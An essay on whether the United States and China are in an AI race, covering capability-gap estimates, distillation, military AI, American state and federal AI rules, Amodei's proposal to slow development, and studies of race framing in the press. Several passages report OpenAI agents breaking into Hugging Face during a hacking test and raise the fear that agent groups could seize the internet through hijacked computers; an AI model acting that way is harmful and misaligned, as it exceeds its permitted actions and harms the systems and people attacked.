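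We cannot infer what the government wants from the founders' ambitions. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) describes Chinese AI as a state-led project in which companies build the technology and officials decide what it is for. In 2026 the government barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated the company's sale to Meta, and later blocked the sale. A state with that much power could order its companies to race, but it could also ignore what they want.

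*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that China's top state-funded institutes are also working on AGI and are looking for routes other than large language models, including giving AI a body. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* adds that advances may take forms that outsiders do not recognize as intelligence. If so, anyone who judged China's effort only by its large clusters could miss something important. The institutes' work is still research into several possible routes, with no sign of a deadline or a national effort behind any one of them.

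Secret work is harder to rule out. Wang warns that the government censors debate about AI, so public discussion in China is a poor guide to what people there think. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to America for security reasons. But the leading Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. German physicists also kept publishing during the Second World War, and Oppenheimer worried that they were only pretending to be ignorant, but their ignorance was real. A hidden project that could overtake the American companies would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, and a lot of electricity in one place.

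China's policy could also change. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised a trillion yuan, about 140 billion dollars, for AI over five years, and its chairman called large models a pillar of national security. But the money was for the whole industry, including robots and new materials. In the same month Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition".

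The American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, either. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that Washington is not always racing, and warns that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe American claims that a race is under way.

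ChinaTalk named two developments that would change its mind about whether China is racing: the government or big investors pooling resources on a large scale, and a change of tone in their public statements. A third sign would be the best Chinese laboratories no longer publishing their work, since Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of the Manhattan Project from missing journal articles. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a company wanting to charge for its models, but all three together would be strong evidence that China was racing.

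### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models differ widely, and some are given in percentages, others in months. The percentages come from Stanford's index, Bloomberg Intelligence (reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

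Two government bodies have measured the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* describes tests by America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes research by Britain's AI Security Institute. In December 2026 ChinaTalk published its own estimate, which builds on work by Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress.

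| Who measured | Date | How far China trails |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI (United States) | 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch | average over time | about 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | 6–7 months |

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. Two models that get 97 and 94 per cent of the answers right on an easy test are about 3 per cent apart, but the same two might score 60 and 40 on a harder one, a gap of a third. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model had 47, or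 28 per cent less. The index had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Stanford, which says the gap has "effectively closed", and others who say it is large may therefore be describing the same models.

A gap in months is easier to interpret. It is the time between the release of a Chinese model and that of an older American model that performs as well. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. DeepSeek had reported rough parity with much newer models, but V4 Pro did worse than that on CAISI's private tests.

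The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Britain's institute measured only cyber tasks and open models, while CAISI tested several subjects and found that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. CAISI also said the gap was widening, though it held steady on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of those measuring it have an interest in the result. According to The Decoder, CAISI probably has a political agenda, and China Daily belongs to the Chinese state.

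Release dates probably make the American lead look shorter than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk article would add about two months for this, making the gap eight or nine months, though its headline estimate remains six to seven. A lead of seven months, give or take two, is a reasonable reading of the evidence, and none of the estimates in months shows China ahead.

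### Copying

Some of China's progress comes from following the United States closely. The best-known method is distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a better one. Chinese companies can also buy training data months after American companies paid a premium for it, and read about techniques that American researchers have already shown to work. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

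ChinaTalk's estimate of how much drafting helps Chinese companies builds on calculations by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months, given how capabilities have improved with computing power in the past. IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, 6.5 months equals two doublings, so distillation helps the Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips. ChinaTalk's author thinks the other forms of drafting help a little more, and concludes that without any drafting China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

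IFP had little evidence, mainly experiments with distilling DeepSeek's R1. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their success. Anthropic, which competes with them, accuses Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

The American companies are now, in effect, testing this. Anthropic and OpenAI have hidden their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow towards 13 months. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of nine months, but the United States has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, so it would be unclear which measure caused a longer lag.

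Many people also believe that China has hidden advantages that will let it catch up, and *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian, 2026) examines several of them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and the main shortage is of advanced chips. Qian also doubts that China is drawing back its talent, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies can use some data that outsiders cannot, but only about 1.1 per cent of the web is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same material.

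### The case for winning

A country that is seven months behind can still be racing, but the people who most want America to win do not all claim that China is racing now. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner mainly argues about what would happen if China reached superintelligence first. He writes that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States and its allies need a healthy lead to have room for error in a dangerous period. He also thinks only American leadership could produce an agreement to stop superintelligence from spreading.

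The Chinese policy documents do not refute this, because they describe what the government wants now, and the Chinese state can redirect its companies quickly. If the American lead is only seven months, a government that waited for proof of a Chinese sprint might get that proof too late. Anyone who thinks a dictatorship with superintelligence would be a permanent disaster has a reason to act even if the chance of one is fairly small.

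This argument depends on the advantage being decisive very quickly. According to a sceptical article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence, and unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States could no more keep a monopoly than it could with the atomic bomb. Nobody can test this directly before superintelligence exists, but Aschenbrenner's view would be more plausible if the leading companies' lead in months kept growing as they used AI to do more of their own research, while chips and copying stayed the same.

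Others think both descriptions are partly right. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. On his account the two countries have different finish lines, so they fail the test of a shared goal. But he also expects Beijing to refuse to slow down to suit Washington, even though China is not sprinting.

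### Competing for customers

In economic uses of AI, there are clearly two participants, and each knows a good deal about the other's products because they are on sale. Their goals overlap. American officials want the world to run on American technology. The Chinese government is mainly interested in its own industries, but it supports free models that have also won users abroad. The companies react to each other's prices. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek V4 cost less than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven tests, and that the American coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese one.

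The governments react too. In 2025 Xi Jinping called for China to mobilize national resources to spread AI through the economy. China has also put $47 billion into the third round of its main chip fund, while American export controls limit what it can buy.

The United States and China are competing in AI, but not over arms. James Lewis argues in his article for CEPA that building AI tools is largely a competition among dozens of private companies, and that the most reliable measures of success are revenue and market share. A Chinese factory that uses AI to cut its costs does not make Americans less safe, and may sell them cheaper goods. American companies can lose customers to Chinese companies, as they did to Japanese companies in the 1980s, but both countries can still get richer.

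Which country is ahead depends on the measure. In Stanford's index, American organizations released 50 major models in 2025 and Chinese ones released 30, while China leads in research papers, patents and installations of industrial robots. Sales and usage figures for each country's systems would show which is winning more customers. The rivalry would start to look more dangerous if the governments began paying companies to sell at a loss to keep the other country's systems out of third countries.

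### The armed forces

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (*Nature*, 2023) criticized talk of AI wiping out humanity but said that an actual arms race in AI-powered military technology was already under way. There is good evidence for this, some of it from before ChatGPT. In 2014 the Pentagon began the Third Offset Strategy, led by Robert Work, which aimed to use autonomous machines and AI to make up for Chinese and Russian gains in missiles. In her 2017 report "Battlefield Singularity", the analyst Elsa Kania found that Chinese military thinkers had studied this strategy carefully and had been very impressed when Google's AlphaGo program defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The Chinese government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

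The United States responded in August 2023, when the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people.

Both countries are developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted fighters. China displayed several kinds of military drone, including large underwater ones, at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Both militaries also want to use language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to 200 million dollars each, and Chinese military researchers have built a tool on Llama, a model that Meta gives away.

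American and Chinese spending on military AI is hard to compare. The Pentagon asked for 13.4 billion dollars for autonomous systems in 2026, but that includes a lot of hardware, so it cannot be compared directly with its earlier requests for AI. China publishes nothing equivalent. "Harnessed Lightning", a 2021 Georgetown University study by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues, used purchasing records to estimate that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than 1.6 billion dollars a year on AI, roughly as much as the Americans. That estimate is too old to show which country spends more now.

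Lewis objects that AI is software, hard to make lethal, and not something that countries stockpile. This is true of a chatbot, but a drone that finds its own target is a weapon. A better objection is that the armed forces might buy such weapons even if the two countries were not racing. The war in Ukraine has persuaded countries that have no quarrel with China to buy drones. AI is also only one part of a larger military rivalry over Taiwan, which would continue without the technology.

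Neither side can be sure what the other has. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that two governments may disagree about the balance of power and each go into a war expecting to win. Replicator, announced in 2023, reportedly delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline rather than thousands. A Chinese analyst who believed the announcement would have overestimated the American force, much as Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force when Khrushchev boasted about it.

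The two governments have agreed on one limit. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspections, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that every nuclear power would respect such a limit, since the Soviet Union built a system that could partly automate a launch.

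Purchasing records would be the best evidence of whether the two armed forces are reacting to each other. If China ordered more weapons that could defeat Replicator's drones, and the Pentagon then asked for more money because of those orders, they would clearly be reacting to each other. If drone purchases in both countries rose only as fast as they did in countries outside the rivalry, the war in Ukraine would be the more likely cause.

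## The race as an argument against rules and against slowing down, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, companies and politicians used the race with China as an argument against a California AI safety bill and for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They also used it in the federal AI Action Plan and in the American debate over whether to slow down AI development. The bill and the ban failed, the plan went ahead, and the debate was still open in December 2026.

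### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, it was the first American bill to require this. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Companies would have needed a way to shut such a model down, and the state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe.

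Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents also said that it would drive companies out of the state and hurt people who build on free models, and that Washington should make the rules. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He did not mention China, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might be as dangerous.

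Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It left out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes. Newsom signed because the bill had changed, even though DeepSeek's release of R1 had strengthened the argument from Chinese competition since his veto.

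### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race". The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran television advertisements about the race. The group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

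On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, largely because they wanted to keep their laws on matters such as child safety and fake images. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the clause was certain to lose. But the vote is a clear exception to a remark by Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

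In November 2025, Republicans were again looking for support for language similar to the ban's, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed.

| Date | Attempt | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An executive order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force |
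| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bill from both parties in the House, would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas, including audits | Sponsor rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

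None of these attempts produced a federal law, but pressure can still lead states to weaken their own. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement.

Other states passed laws anyway. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, in the same month as the executive order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had asked him to veto it. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

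By late 2026 the industry was arguing less about China and more about the cost of state laws. CCIA estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars by 2035, though the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which CCIA's head complained that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they would need to do it. One of his opponents, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to override state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

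### "Winning the Race"

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Its first line says that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan called for fewer federal rules, faster construction of data centres and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they gave out money, a milder way of discouraging the laws that the Senate had just refused to ban.

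The plan also contained safety measures. It called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Officials who believe in a race can therefore support some rules, particularly when they expect an enemy to exploit the lack of them.

Rivalry with China probably influenced the plan's language more than its direction. President Trump had promised to cancel Biden's rules before R1 appeared, and his advisers could have justified much the same plan by citing jobs and growth.

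The language still had an effect abroad. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant say that its first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, and at the same conference the Chinese premier proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. But it suggests how talk of a race could create one, by weakening the people in the rival country who want restraint.

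### Three assumptions

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind such policies the Regulation Sacrifice. It is the belief that an extra month of speed adds more to a country's security than rules could by preventing danger. He asks whether giving up rules would help a country win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. He says it would help only if three assumptions were true, and he rejects all three.

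The first assumption is that moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Such percentages depend heavily on the tests, and estimates in months put China fairly steadily about seven months behind. A country can stay seven months ahead for years even if its rival matches each model within seven months. But Abiri is right that America loses some of the advantage it gains by skipping safety work, because Chinese companies copy part of it. The assumption would hold if the leader's AI began improving itself so quickly that no rival could keep up, which nobody can yet rule out.

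The second assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules often help, because companies invest more readily when they know what the law requires. He says that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", but both carmakers also received large subsidies. Most of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, and one review he cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is better evidence that rules do little harm than that they help.

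AI rules differ in how much they burden companies. Publishing a safety plan would cost little for a company that spends billions on computing power, while a limit on computing power would deliberately slow it down. Investors do not seem to expect rules that would slow companies much. After the Democrats' victories in the 2026 elections, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reported that analysts still expected strong spending on AI in 2027.

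The third assumption is that giving up rules makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks the country would soon face more cyberattacks and false information, then biological weapons made with AI's help, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. His biological example is the most persuasive, because screening DNA orders does not delay AI companies. The Action Plan called for screening for the same reason.

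His argument about cyberattacks is harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The attack supports Abiri's view that a country's own systems can endanger it. But SB 53, which requires plans and reports, had been in force for six months in California, where OpenAI is based, and it did not prevent the attack. Rules that could prevent one would have to affect how companies test their models, and would probably slow the companies more than SB 53 does.

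### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of a race also changes how much danger people will accept. They compare today's AI companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He helped develop the idea of a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

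Starr thought that engineers should measure a risk and that the public, through its representatives, should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both. The companies also borrow terms such as "safety case", which in engineering means a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, and apply them much more loosely. The supposed race makes this easier to defend, because almost any risk looks acceptable if the alternative is Chinese dominance. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military uses, where they expect unreliable AI to leave American forces weaker than China's.

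Cold War safety practices were less careful than their comparison suggests. While engineers were setting limits for reactors, the American government was testing nuclear weapons in Nevada and assuring people downwind that the fallout was harmless. This weakens the case for the Cold War as a model but supports the main argument, because in weapons testing a real arms race did lower the safety standard officials applied.

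### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The most explicit link between safety and China's position came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wanted AI development to slow down. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that the leading companies improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

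Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would stop companies from training models. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to check that both sides were complying.

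He also wrote that pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He expected those projects to take the risks that the Americans were avoiding and, if nothing went wrong, to give China the power to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wanted the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking machines, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries.

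Amodei thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but the American lead over China is only about seven months, or nine at most. By his own rule, American companies could not slow down for that long unless they first extended the lead or China agreed to slow down too.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal, but China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan "a response to Chinese competition" and complained that it left China out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The complaint was partly unfair, because Amodei's third step includes China. But he asked Beijing to cooperate in the same essay in which he asked Washington to cut off China's supply of chips. China Daily also said that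 the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone.

### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that any lead would be large enough for the United States to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that the country needed to be further ahead before it could comfortably do so. She asked how far, and nobody had a clear answer. As far as she could tell from American policy, the United States would always want a larger lead.

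She thinks the reason is psychological. However far Chinese models trail in tests, people point to some other supposed advantage, such as China's electricity, and they often treat the Chinese government's ambitions as already achieved. Trying to extend the lead can also defeat its purpose, because one way to do it is to let AI do more of the work of building AI, one of the two developments that alarmed Amodei.

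Her conversations in Washington are only anecdotes, and a government can reasonably want a lead without knowing exactly how large it should be. But a country that will slow down only when it feels safe needs some idea of when that would be. Otherwise it can keep putting off the slowdown, however large its lead gets. A very large lead could also be dangerous. The writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) warns in *The Race to What?* that it might tempt China's leaders to act against Taiwan or American companies while they still could.

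A ChinaTalk article tries to estimate how two kinds of slowdown would affect the lead. The first limits what companies put into their models, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. Each step up in ability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gives up many of its chips falls back less than one might expect.

A rough calculation suggests that American companies could give up half of their computing power and stay ahead. Their sixteenfold advantage is worth about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling, before rivals recover half of it by copying. After giving up half, they would still have eight times as much computing power as their rivals, worth just under ten months. They would be about five months ahead if copying recovered half of that, or about three months ahead if copying remained worth as many months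 as it is now. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such limits would take away part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. The effect of limits on using AI for research is harder to estimate and could be larger.

In the second kind of slowdown, companies keep building but wait longer before releasing each model. If they waited another six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to copy, so the gap between the two countries' best models might not change much. This would not be pacing, as the article admits, because the models would keep improving inside the companies. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

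Both estimates rest on little evidence about how much copying helps, and both assume it will continue. If American companies stop it, their lead should grow, but China will then be less likely to slow down when they slow down. Even so, ChinaTalk's calculation is the best reason to doubt that the United States must choose between rules and its lead. It suggests that America could adopt some limits without an agreement with Beijing.

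### Talking to Beijing

The American and Chinese governments were talking about AI by the autumn, though earlier in the year Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In September their officials discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China calls the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

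The channel could matter in a case like Hugging Face. If American agents broke into a Chinese system by accident, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, one investor said that the real questions were what counted as an incident and who would answer at each end.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Trump told NBC that some minimum safeguards would be a good thing, and when asked what they were, he said the two leaders had not gone into definitions. On the same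 day he told the other leaders at the summit that he opposed global rules on AI.

The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had moved to tighten its chip restrictions, and China was threatening to retaliate.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump felt able to talk because he was confident that America was ahead, though Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely. If Chan is right about Trump, the belief that China is catching up makes talks harder, and the mistaken perceptions Qian describes affect diplomacy as well as lawmaking.

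### After the midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped them, and that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI set up one of those groups, Leading the Future, to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

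The two main funding networks had mixed results. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, though many were in safe seats. Its opponent, Public First, which Amodei helped to fund, backed 17 candidates, and ten won, including Wiener. Leading the Future also helped defeat Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, in a primary in June. Voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning rules or required approval.

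By early December, lawmakers were proposing measures ranging from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Trump still opposed regulation and could veto any federal law, so the states were likely to act first. Congress seemed closer to agreement on selling fewer chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties for stricter controls in the annual defence bill.

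Since people invoked China in all four decisions, the argument cannot by itself explain why the results differed. It did little to help the ban on state laws, which threatened protections that voters and governors already valued. It suited the Action Plan because the White House already wanted fewer rules. Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed SB 1047 if its opponents had never mentioned China, but he had other reasons to veto it and did not cite China.

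The argument has more influence over pacing, because the best-known advocate of slowing down has accepted it. Under Amodei's rule, the time available for safety work depends on an estimate of how far behind China is. If officials believed the lead was three months instead of seven, they would allow less than half as much time, even if the estimate was wrong.

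## Does the wording change what people want?

Opponents of AI rules invoked China with mixed success between 2024 and 2026. That record leaves open whether talk of a race changes what ordinary people want, and the evidence on the question is thin. In the main American experiment, the researchers told every participant that an arms race was beginning, so they could not measure the effect of that claim. In 2026 polls, voters tended to favour safety rules even when the question warned that China might take the lead.

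### How often the press called it a race

In 2020, researchers at Georgetown's CSET published "Mainframes", a study of how the press describes AI. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters and the American publications Defense One and Foreign Affairs for the "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more parties.

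Their definition included military terms such as "arms race", historical ones such as "Sputnik moment", and phrases about territory ("supremacy in Europe") or scarce resources ("battle for talent"). It also included any other rivalry, such as one between two companies, so the results cover much more than the rivalry between the United States and China.

The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. The researchers thought reporting on AI had become more varied. The peak came two years before the Chinese plan that set off American talk of a race with China, so the earlier articles were probably about other rivalries.

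The researchers also sorted uses of the frame by purpose. A reporter who writes that two countries are competing over AI uses it to explain the world, a senator who says the same thing to get money for research uses it to motivate a change, and a scholar who calls the phrase misleading criticizes it. Most uses were explanations, though motivation and criticism took a growing share. Both were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion pieces, than in Reuters. The people who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad.

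Because two of these three publications are for specialists, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) then searched a much wider range in *Contending Frames*. Of 7.9 million articles from 325 news sources in the United States, 125,567 mentioned AI, and only 1,702 of those used the competition frame. The frame's share was 1.3 per cent in 2020, but it was still more common than any of the other three they compared, which were killer robots, job losses and an economic gold rush.

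The true share was probably higher, because the search counted an article only if a word such as "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI. The researchers checked 250 articles and found six that the search had wrongly missed, which they considered a small number. But six in 250 is 2.4 per cent, and the search had found any of the four frames in only 2.6 per cent of articles, so it may have missed almost as many as it found.

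More than a quarter of the AI articles came from PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, while the database left out the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 3 per cent of the *New York Times*'s AI articles used the competition frame, compared with 1 per cent of PR Newswire's. Even so, most articles about AI in those years did not describe a race.

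These counts stop in 2020, before ChatGPT, the chip controls and DeepSeek, and there seems to be no comparable count of news articles since. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words of talk about AI by politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in Europe and America. He found that a frame he calls "Journey-Race" was one of the four dominant ones. Industry speakers used it consistently, while campaigners and academics switched between many different frames. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, likewise lists the geopolitical frame among the three most prominent in American AI policy debate, along with the economic and the ethical. Race language may therefore be much more familiar to policymakers than to news readers.

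### The experiment of 2018

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested how arguments about a race affect opinion. In June 2018 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them. All the participants first read that "Leading analysts believe that an 'AI arms race' is beginning", in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of about 500.

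The control group read nothing more. The second group read a nationalist message, which said that some military and industry leaders wanted the government to spend much more on AI to stay ahead of China. The message quoted a leaked memo by an American security official, who wrote that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" had put it on a path to getting there first.

The third group read a message about the risk of war. It warned that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not understand and could not control, leading to catastrophic accidents such as a rapid escalation involving nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

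The fourth group read a message about common humanity. It gave the same warning about accidents, word for word, but ended by quoting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI "could be the worst event in the history of our civilization" but could do good for the whole world if managed properly.

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order, on a scale from 2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

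| Message | People | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 493 | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The message about the risk of war lowered support for military investment, and this was the only clear effect. Zhang and Dafoe describe it as a 27 per cent fall in agreement, but that figure refers to the average score, which fell from about 0.61 to about 0.45 on a scale four points wide. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

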